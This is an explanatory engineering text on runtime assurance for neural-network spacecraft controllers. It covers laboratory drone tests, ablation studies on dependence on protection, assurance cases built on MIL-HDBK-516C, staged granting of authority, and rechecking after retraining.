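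In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a safety filter in a laboratory by flying a quadrotor drone inside a cage along the path of a spacecraft inspecting a client. In the first three experiments, the scale was 65 to 1, so a 1.5-centimetre error in the drone's position represented an error of about a metre in the spacecraft's.

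In one set of experiments, the controller and filter used a simulated position, and the drone only reproduced the simulated motion. In the other set, the controller and filter used noisy camera measurements of the drone's actual position.

The team tested the filter with a conventional controller designed to fly straight into the client. With simulated positions, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft exactly at its limit of 10 metres between the two centres. With measured positions, the spacecraft crossed the limit and then hovered around it. Dunlap and colleagues point out that the filter still prevented a complete failure, since the controller would otherwise have continued to the client's centre. But the study treats each vehicle as a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so any distance under 10 metres between centres is a collision.

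The filter did what its equations required, but its designers had assumed exact measurements and put no margin between the limit and contact. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter that allows for errors in position and speed, which would probably have stopped earlier. They describe the change as minor, and it may be, but the size of the margin depends on the noise of the real sensors, so a team has to measure that noise first.

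The networks in this study had trained without the filter. In the simulated-position test, the filter often had to slow the spacecraft down. This kept the spacecraft within its speed limits and reduced the total velocity change by 10 metres per second, but it also pulled the orbit inwards, so the spacecraft missed some of the points it was supposed to inspect. With measured positions and no filter, the network's thrust commands fluctuated rapidly in response to measurement noise. The network was also issuing commands 25 to 50 times as often as in training, which may have contributed to the fluctuations.

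In both network runs that used measured positions, the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall until a separate protection system took over. The laboratory uses this system to keep drones from hitting the walls or each other. Its intervention complicates the results, because the drone's later motion depended partly on a system that no spacecraft would have. When several layers of protection are active, the test report should record which one acted at every step.

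### Testing with the protection switched off

A protected controller can pass all these tests because its protection is controlling the vehicle most of the time. Suppose a network in training keeps approaching the client too fast, and the protection brakes every time. The vehicle arrives safely, and the network is rewarded. If the training algorithm credits the reward to the network's own command, it reinforces the unsafe approach, and the trained network works only when the protection brakes for it.

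In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. The team trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, using two training algorithms and several forms of runtime assurance. They tested each network 100 times with the protection on and 100 times with it off. A docking counted as successful if the vehicle came within 20 metres of the client at less than 0.2 metres per second.

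The table gives the docking results for one of the two algorithms. The protection simulated the fallback and switched to it at the last moment. Each figure is an average over ten networks. "Penalty" means the network lost a little reward whenever the protection intervened.

| Task and training | Success with protection on | Success with protection off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in a plane, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
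| Docking in a plane, with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, with penalty | 89% | 92% |

Without protection, the networks in the first row are the worst of the four groups, but an assessor who saw only their 92% would think they were the best. The penalty helped in both tasks but did not reliably prevent dependence.

Whether a network became dependent could also vary with the random seed, even when training was otherwise identical. Evidence about the training method is therefore not enough, and the team has to test the exact weights that will fly.

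Success rates can also hide a network's dependence on protection. When the monitor used a formula instead of a simulation, networks trained without a penalty succeeded at two-dimensional docking 85% of the time with protection and 83% without it. But with protection on, the fallback was in control for about 242 of 349 time steps in an average run. With protection off, the networks broke a limit on about 155 of 230 steps. They succeeded by flying too fast for most of the approach. Comparable networks trained with the penalty broke a limit on only about one step per run. The test therefore has to count violations and interventions as well as successes.

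Networks trained to copy the protection's corrections did worst. In the same docking task, they never docked, with or without protection. The pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on replacement commands also did badly.

#### Whether to train with protection at all

The 2026 framework recommends guardrails during training because they speed up learning by keeping the network in safe states. Hamilton and colleagues found some support for this with one of their two algorithms. Overall, however, their most consistent networks were trained without guardrails but with a penalty for breaking limits. Networks trained with both came second. Simulated crashes do no harm, so a team that trains only in simulation has little reason to risk the network becoming dependent on guardrails.

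Some researchers treat reliance on the protection as an advantage. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes networks that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, which saves communication. Training without protection shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 on a simulated pendulum, cart and quadrotor. The paper attributes this to the safety floor that protection provides, which allows longer waits. Such reliance suits a device that needs to save bandwidth and can tolerate an occasional failure. Near another spacecraft, the same reliance would make the protection part of normal operation, so any fault in it would immediately put the vehicle at risk.

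Tests with the protection off measure how often the network would break a limit on its own, which determines how reliable the protection must be. By the earlier risk calculation, a network that needs protection on every approach requires protection 100 times more reliable than a network that needs it on one approach in 100.

#### How to run the tests

The comparison is fairest when the runs with and without protection use the same starting states and simulated noise, so that protection is the only difference. Most of this work belongs in simulation and the hardware tests, where the team can let a run end in a collision.

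Flights in shadow mode can add evidence because they also test the network without its protection. On AFRL's satellite, the network had to avoid the Sun without help from the guardrails. InnoCube's first flight tested the opposite change, because its network had trained without the tighter wheel limits but had to fly with them. The version that flew in December had trained with those limits, and nobody has flown it without them.

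A docking team could run both kinds of test in orbit by giving its software the position of an imaginary client in empty space, where the vehicle would have nothing to hit if the protection failed. On the first approaches, the protection would run in shadow mode while the network flew alone. The team would then switch the protection on and replace the network with a controller that deliberately flies at the imaginary client, as Dunlap and colleagues did in the laboratory. The fallback would have to fire real thrusters to avoid it.

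## Building the assurance case and deciding on approval

By the end of testing, a team may have hundreds of proofs, reviews and test logs, each about a small part of the spacecraft. An assurance case connects them to the approver's decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

The case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the spacecraft will not enter the keep-out zone". The context is the spacecraft, client and conditions the claim covers. In the argument, engineers break the claim into smaller ones and explain why these are enough to establish it. They support the smallest claims with evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a digital model of British airspace, also lists assumptions and justifications as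 separate elements. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, reasoning in parallelograms and evidence in circles.

It is easy to leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. A proof that the switch selects the fallback at 12 metres is good evidence about the switch, but it supports a claim about collisions only if the measured distance is right. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such extra premises "side claims".

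A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the team either refutes each defeater that affects it or accepts that defeater as a residual doubt. People who build a case for a system tend to look for evidence in its favour, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for defeaters. One way to search is to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false.

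*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity so that reviewers can check why the team dismissed it. To dismiss DART's known GPS velocity error in writing, the team would have had to give a reason. If they had written that the navigation software ignored that velocity, a reviewer could have discovered that it didn't.

Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of five supporting claims, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

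### The MIL-HDBK-516C study

MIL-HDBK-516C is a 2014 handbook of the criteria the US military uses to judge whether an aircraft is airworthy. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a neural network behind a safety filter could satisfy these criteria. It cites earlier work showing that a switching design could satisfy them for a simple adaptive controller.

They argue that the handbook assumes engineers can verify the controller directly. In their notation, the reasoning is

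$$C_v\wedge V_v\;\therefore\;V_p$$

where C_v stands for the verified properties of the controller, V_v for those of the vehicle, and V_p for the safety of the vehicle under control. With runtime assurance, it becomes

$$C'_v\wedge R_v\wedge V'_v\;\therefore\;V_p$$

where R_v stands for the properties of the protection, and C′_v and V′_v are sets of properties that should be easier to verify. The handbook has no place for R_v, so the applicant has to explain why the second line is as good as the first.

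The study used an abstract design with four components: the network, the filter, a command component that configures them both, and a recorder. Rowanhill and colleagues treated everything except the recorder's monitoring as safety-critical. They worked through the relevant criteria in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems and software). The handbook's verification methods were practical for most of these criteria, but two fitted badly because they would have required complete verification of the network's behavior.

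Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events. According to the study, the control software cannot contribute to a hazardous state if the filter enforces a limit that excludes that state. This argument only partly satisfies the criterion, because it covers only the hazards for which the filter has a limit. It would not cover the jet wash behind another aircraft, for example, if nobody had written a limit for it.

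Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the processing system. The study treats keeping the vehicle within its safety limits as a main requirement of the control function, and engineers can test a filter against that requirement in steps. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for this argument. But testing the filter does not verify that the network performs its task well, so an authority that read "every function" literally could still ask for more verification.

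Both arguments have the same top claim, that the combined system is safe even when the network's command is not. Every command passes through the filter, which releases only those that satisfy the limits. For this to be true, the barrier functions must correctly represent the limits, some command must satisfy all of them, and the filter must find such a command in time. The proof is by induction, showing that if the vehicle satisfies the barrier functions at one step, the filter can keep it satisfying them at the next.

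The full argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. The published breakdown by type totals 55, including one goal left to the implementer, so some items may be counted twice. The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses. There are also eight analyses of requirements and assumptions, eight analyses of simulation inputs, six reviews and five sets of simulation results. For the barrier functions alone, an applicant would need a table of the largest disturbances, known delays, plots of the vehicle's response in extreme cases, and the authority's sign-off on the limits.

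Rowanhill and colleagues show what evidence to collect, but they did not collect it for a real vehicle, and they report no ruling by an airworthiness authority. They leave hardware and software faults to the handbook's standard methods. They also lacked time for other important sections of the handbook, including 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. An assessor of a learned controller would probably have the most questions about those areas.

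A new edition of the handbook came out after the study, on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026). It replaces the old criterion statements with a standard and a method of compliance, and separates the checks needed before flight testing from the rest. A team reusing the study's arguments will have to match them to the new text.

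### What carries over to a spacecraft

No spacecraft authority is known to require MIL-HDBK-516C, so a team that uses it would be borrowing its method of argument. Sections 14 and 15 transfer fairly well because similar questions about hazards and software integration arise in orbit. The criteria for aircraft handling do not transfer, and the team has to write its own criteria for propellant, radiation and relative orbital motion.

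The study's definition of a safe command also needs changing. It covers the present and all later times, but only while the system has uninterrupted control and the vehicle carries out the command correctly. A spacecraft that loses power near its client is outside that definition, yet it may drift into the client hours later. The spacecraft's assurance case therefore has to cover what happens after control is lost, as well as thrusters that do not carry out commands correctly.

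### A case for an inspection spacecraft

Suppose a small spacecraft will photograph a dead satellite in a low circular orbit. The keep-out zone is a sphere with a radius of 50 metres around the satellite. A neural network with frozen weights chooses the spacecraft's thrust. The fallback is a burn that puts the spacecraft on the tilted ellipse described earlier, which extends 100 metres above and below the satellite and needs no further thrust.

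Evidence could support a claim that gives a probability and a period, but nobody can demonstrate that the spacecraft will never enter the zone. For example, the claim could be that the chance of entry is below one in 10,000 per inspection, from the start of the inspection until 24 hours after any loss of control. Five other claims support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Question for the assessor to ask |
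|---|---|---|
| Limits: a spacecraft that obeys them stays out of the zone | Hazard analysis; the error distribution behind each margin | How could the spacecraft enter the zone without first breaking a limit? |
| Switch: it hands over while the fallback can still work | Proof of the logic; longest calculation times; injected faults | What happens with the oldest data and the slowest calculation together? |
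| Fallback: it works from every state in which the switch can call it | Proof with real thrust limits and one thruster out; propellant budget | Which permitted state brings the spacecraft closest to the zone, and how close? |
| Independence: no single fault defeats both the network and the protection | List of everything they share; tests with the network's computer off | Which false range reading would both of them accept? |
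| Operating conditions: the flight stays within the assumptions of the other four | Permitted lighting, client rotation and propellant; checks before and during each inspection | What detects a departure from these conditions, and what happens next? |

The team can start from the limits listed in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, which include a minimum separation, a speed limit that tightens near the client, a cap on fuel use, and a requirement that the spacecraft's natural motion keep it clear of the client if its thrusters fail. The last limit covers what the aircraft definition leaves out.

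#### The weakest step

The weakest step is the assumed bound on navigation error. Suppose the fallback begins its ellipse e metres higher than the navigation system estimates, and moves backwards δ metres per second too slowly. If nothing else is wrong, the relative-motion equations give the smallest possible distance from the client's centre, wherever along the orbit the ellipse begins:

$$d_{\min}=A-7e-\frac{4\delta}{n}$$

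Here A is the ellipse's intended height, 100 metres, and n is the orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second. The formula applies while the result is positive. On its own, the speed error of 1 centimetre per second considered earlier still leaves 61 metres, and a height error of 5 metres leaves 65. Together, the two errors allow a pass at 26 metres, inside the 50-metre zone, but a team that tested them separately would conclude that the fallback respects the zone.

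Doubling the ellipse's height to 200 metres raises that figure to 126 metres, which solves the problem only if 5 metres and 1 centimetre per second are the largest navigation errors. Those figures come from sensors viewing a particular satellite in changing light, and ground tests cannot reproduce every view. The same figures also set the margins behind the limits and the distance at which the switch hands over control, so one wrong figure could invalidate several claims.

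Before the network flies near the client, the team could strengthen this step by comparing the navigation estimate with an independent measurement from a safe distance, in every kind of lighting it wants to use. If the errors were too large with the Sun behind the client, the approver could exclude that lighting from the context and approve the rest.

### Granting authority in stages

An approver can approve the network for only part of the mission. A joint group set up by the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, developed a scale for such decisions. The scale, described in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), rates a system from 1 to 9 separately for technical readiness and for trust.

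Readiness level 5 includes tests on a stand-in vehicle, and level 6 requires flight-quality code on the flight computer. Level 7 can include a real spacecraft manoeuvring around a simulated one. At level 8, the system has passed its formal tests for the intended mission, and at level 9 it has succeeded on several programmes. The trust levels depend on who finds the system acceptable and understandable. The designer judges levels 1 and 2, a tester 3 and 4, and an operator 5 to 8, in increasingly realistic conditions. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators. High trust with low readiness indicates overconfidence, and the reverse indicates that operators are neglecting a system that works.

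The scale is a useful checklist but a weak basis for approval, because it doesn't specify failure rates or required numbers of trials. Its definitions first mention runtime assurance at level 7, and only as something the system "may" have, although designers in the paper's docking example compare prototypes at level 3. Level 3 is a better time to consider it, because the fallback affects the choice of thrusters and sensors. The software description at level 7 also repeats the one at level 3, including "early prototypes" of the code. This looks like an editing error, since level 6 already requires flight standards.

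For the inspection spacecraft, authority could grow in four stages.

| Stage | What the network may do | What to establish before the next stage | Approximate readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing; a conventional controller flies while the network and protection record their commands | Navigation errors and calculation times stay within their assumed bounds | 7 |
| Short supervised trials | Fly for a few minutes at a time, far from the client and in radio contact | Margins match predictions; the fallback has made a real burn | 7 to 8 |
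| Bounded authority | Complete inspections at approved distances and in approved lighting | Interventions are steady in number, and engineers can explain each one | 8 |
| Routine use | Inspect throughout the approved conditions | Monitoring continues | 9, once several programmes have succeeded |

During the supervised trials, operators can approve the spacecraft's plans before it acts on them, as they do for each phase of the approach in Hobbs and Lyons's docking example. They can judge a planned path this way, but not the individual thrust commands, which may come several times a second. Hobbs and Lyons also suggest testing two cooperating spacecraft 50 kilometres apart while their software treats them as one kilometre apart. This exercises the real thrusters and communications without the risk of collision, though it can't test the close-range sensors.

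NASA followed a similar path with AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to examine. Engineers sent it to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years into the mission, when they were more willing to accept the risk. They let it do more of the steps over time before allowing it to make an observation. It entered routine use on Curiosity in May 2016 and became part of Perseverance's primary mission. This precedent supports giving a learned controller authority gradually, but the controller's mistakes could be much more serious, since a poor approach to another spacecraft could destroy both, while a poor choice of rock wastes an observation.

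The few flights at each stage cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000. Thirty inspections without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below about 10%. The decision to move to the next stage should therefore depend on data that every flight provides many times over, such as the navigation error and the margin to each limit. A flight that ended safely but used most of its margin is a reason to delay the next stage.

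#### The operator's role

In AFRL's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme, the operator works "on the loop", supervising a spacecraft that acts without waiting for approval. Before the mission, the operator picks one of several trained networks, perhaps one that saves fuel or one that finishes sooner. In the prototype interface, the operator can also set the value of each limit, rank the limits, and turn some of them off. A timeline would show when and why the protection intervened. If the network performs unacceptably, the operator can override it with scripted commands.

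These controls could invalidate an assurance case, because an operator who turned off or halved the separation limit would be flying an unapproved system. The interface should let operators tighten the hard limits but never loosen them, and the assessor should ask whether the scripted commands also pass through the protection. Each network on the menu needs its own tests with the protection.

The programme left studies of real operators to future work, so there is no published evidence that the interface helps them intervene correctly. AFRL's *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* (2024) points out that operators cannot see a satellite and have only its telemetry. If the telemetry comes from a faulty navigation system, the operator will see the same false picture as the network. An approver should count the operator as an independent barrier only if the operator has a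 separate source of information and enough time to use it.

### Withdrawing authority

The approval should specify in advance the conditions for reducing the network's authority, because a team will be reluctant to stop during a successful mission. The clearest sign that a reduction is needed is a rising intervention rate. If the protection intervened an average of twice per inspection during the trials, five inspections should produce about 10 interventions. If interventions occur independently, 18 or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The team should count a burst of rapid switching as one intervention, since a single noisy minute could otherwise account for most of the total.

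A sudden fall to zero also needs an explanation. The network may have improved, or the monitor may no longer be receiving valid data. Other signs may appear before any intervention:

- navigation errors outside the range assumed in the case
- calculation times close to the deadline
- more propellant used per inspection than predicted
- a high outlier score from a watchdog
- a client that has begun to rotate differently

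The response should depend on the warning sign. An unexplained increase in interventions could send the network back to supervised trials, while a navigation error beyond the assumed bound should end the inspection at once, because the fallback's proof no longer applies. If the spacecraft may be out of contact, it needs to make the decision to end the inspection itself.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning systems, describes projects that connect the assurance case to monitoring in operation. One project links an automotive case to a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. In another, changes detected in operation can trigger updated evidence and a new safety evaluation. For the spacecraft, the team could attach each warning sign to the claim it would undermine. If calculation times rose, for instance,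 the team would reopen the claim about the switch and therefore the top claim.

### Retraining after launch

A team that retrains its network on the ground and uploads the new weights may argue that it needs no new approval, because the protection doesn't depend on any assumptions about the network and the proofs cover any command the network could send. This is a strong argument for keeping the existing proofs.

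But the risk the approver accepted depends on the network as well as the proofs. Rowanhill and colleagues include a term for the controller, C′_v, in their notation even with the protection in place. If the new network needs protection ten times as often as the old one, the risk is ten times higher. Timing can also change. In processor tests by Dunlap and colleagues, the same filter's slowest runs took far longer with one network than with another.

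A change in fuel use can be just as serious. Suppose the spacecraft has enough propellant for a velocity change of 12 metres per second and must reserve 4 for a retreat. A network that uses 1.5 per inspection could complete five. If a retrained version gets better pictures but uses 2.5 per inspection, it could complete only three, and a schedule of five would use up the reserve.

Further training can make a network safer when driving alone but make the vehicle more dangerous when a monitor protects it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with simulated cars in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved a driving network at five points in its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without an emergency braking monitor that stayed the same throughout. The monitor used a laser sensor and simple calculations of braking distance.

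With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road and no monitor, the second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.51 times. With the monitor on, however, the fifth version crashed 18% more often than the second, because the monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes but only 60% of the fifth's. The later network had learned to avoid many of the easy dangers, and a larger share of the remaining dangers were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

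These cars were extremely unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their monitor also had no proven recoverable set. If a spacecraft's protection has a sound proof, it should stop every unsafe command as long as its assumptions hold, however the network changes. The remaining risk comes from failed assumptions, and the network affects how much those failures matter. For example, a 20-metre range error that the monitor misses is harmless if the old network inspects from 150 metres, but it could put the spacecraft inside the 50-metre zone if the new one inspects from 65 metres.

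The team can keep the proofs of the switch and fallback if their code, limits and assumptions have not changed, but it should repeat the checks below with the exact weights it will upload.

| What may change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| How often the network needs protection | Violation and intervention rates, with the protection off and on |
| The kinds of danger it creates | Joint tests of the network and protection, including sensor and thruster faults |
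| Calculation time | Longest run times of the network and filter on the flight processor |
| Propellant use | The reserve for a retreat and the number of inspections allowed |
| Where and how fast it flies | Distances, speeds and lighting against the approved operating conditions |
| The uploaded file | That it matches the tested version, and that operators can restore the old one |

The new network should also regain authority in stages. On a machine learning scale summarised in the readiness paper by Hobbs and colleagues, a system returns to level 7 after any change prompted by monitoring or user feedback. For the inspection spacecraft, that would mean another period in shadow mode and a few supervised trials. If updates will be frequent, the team could ask the authority to approve the update procedure once, with fixed tests and pass marks, instead of negotiating approval for each new network.

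No standard procedure exists yet. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues expect regular updates from the ground to come next and training on board later, but they acknowledge that nobody has established concrete verification steps for either. Training on board would be much harder to approve, because the weights could change after every test and the assurance case could not rely on the network's good behaviour.
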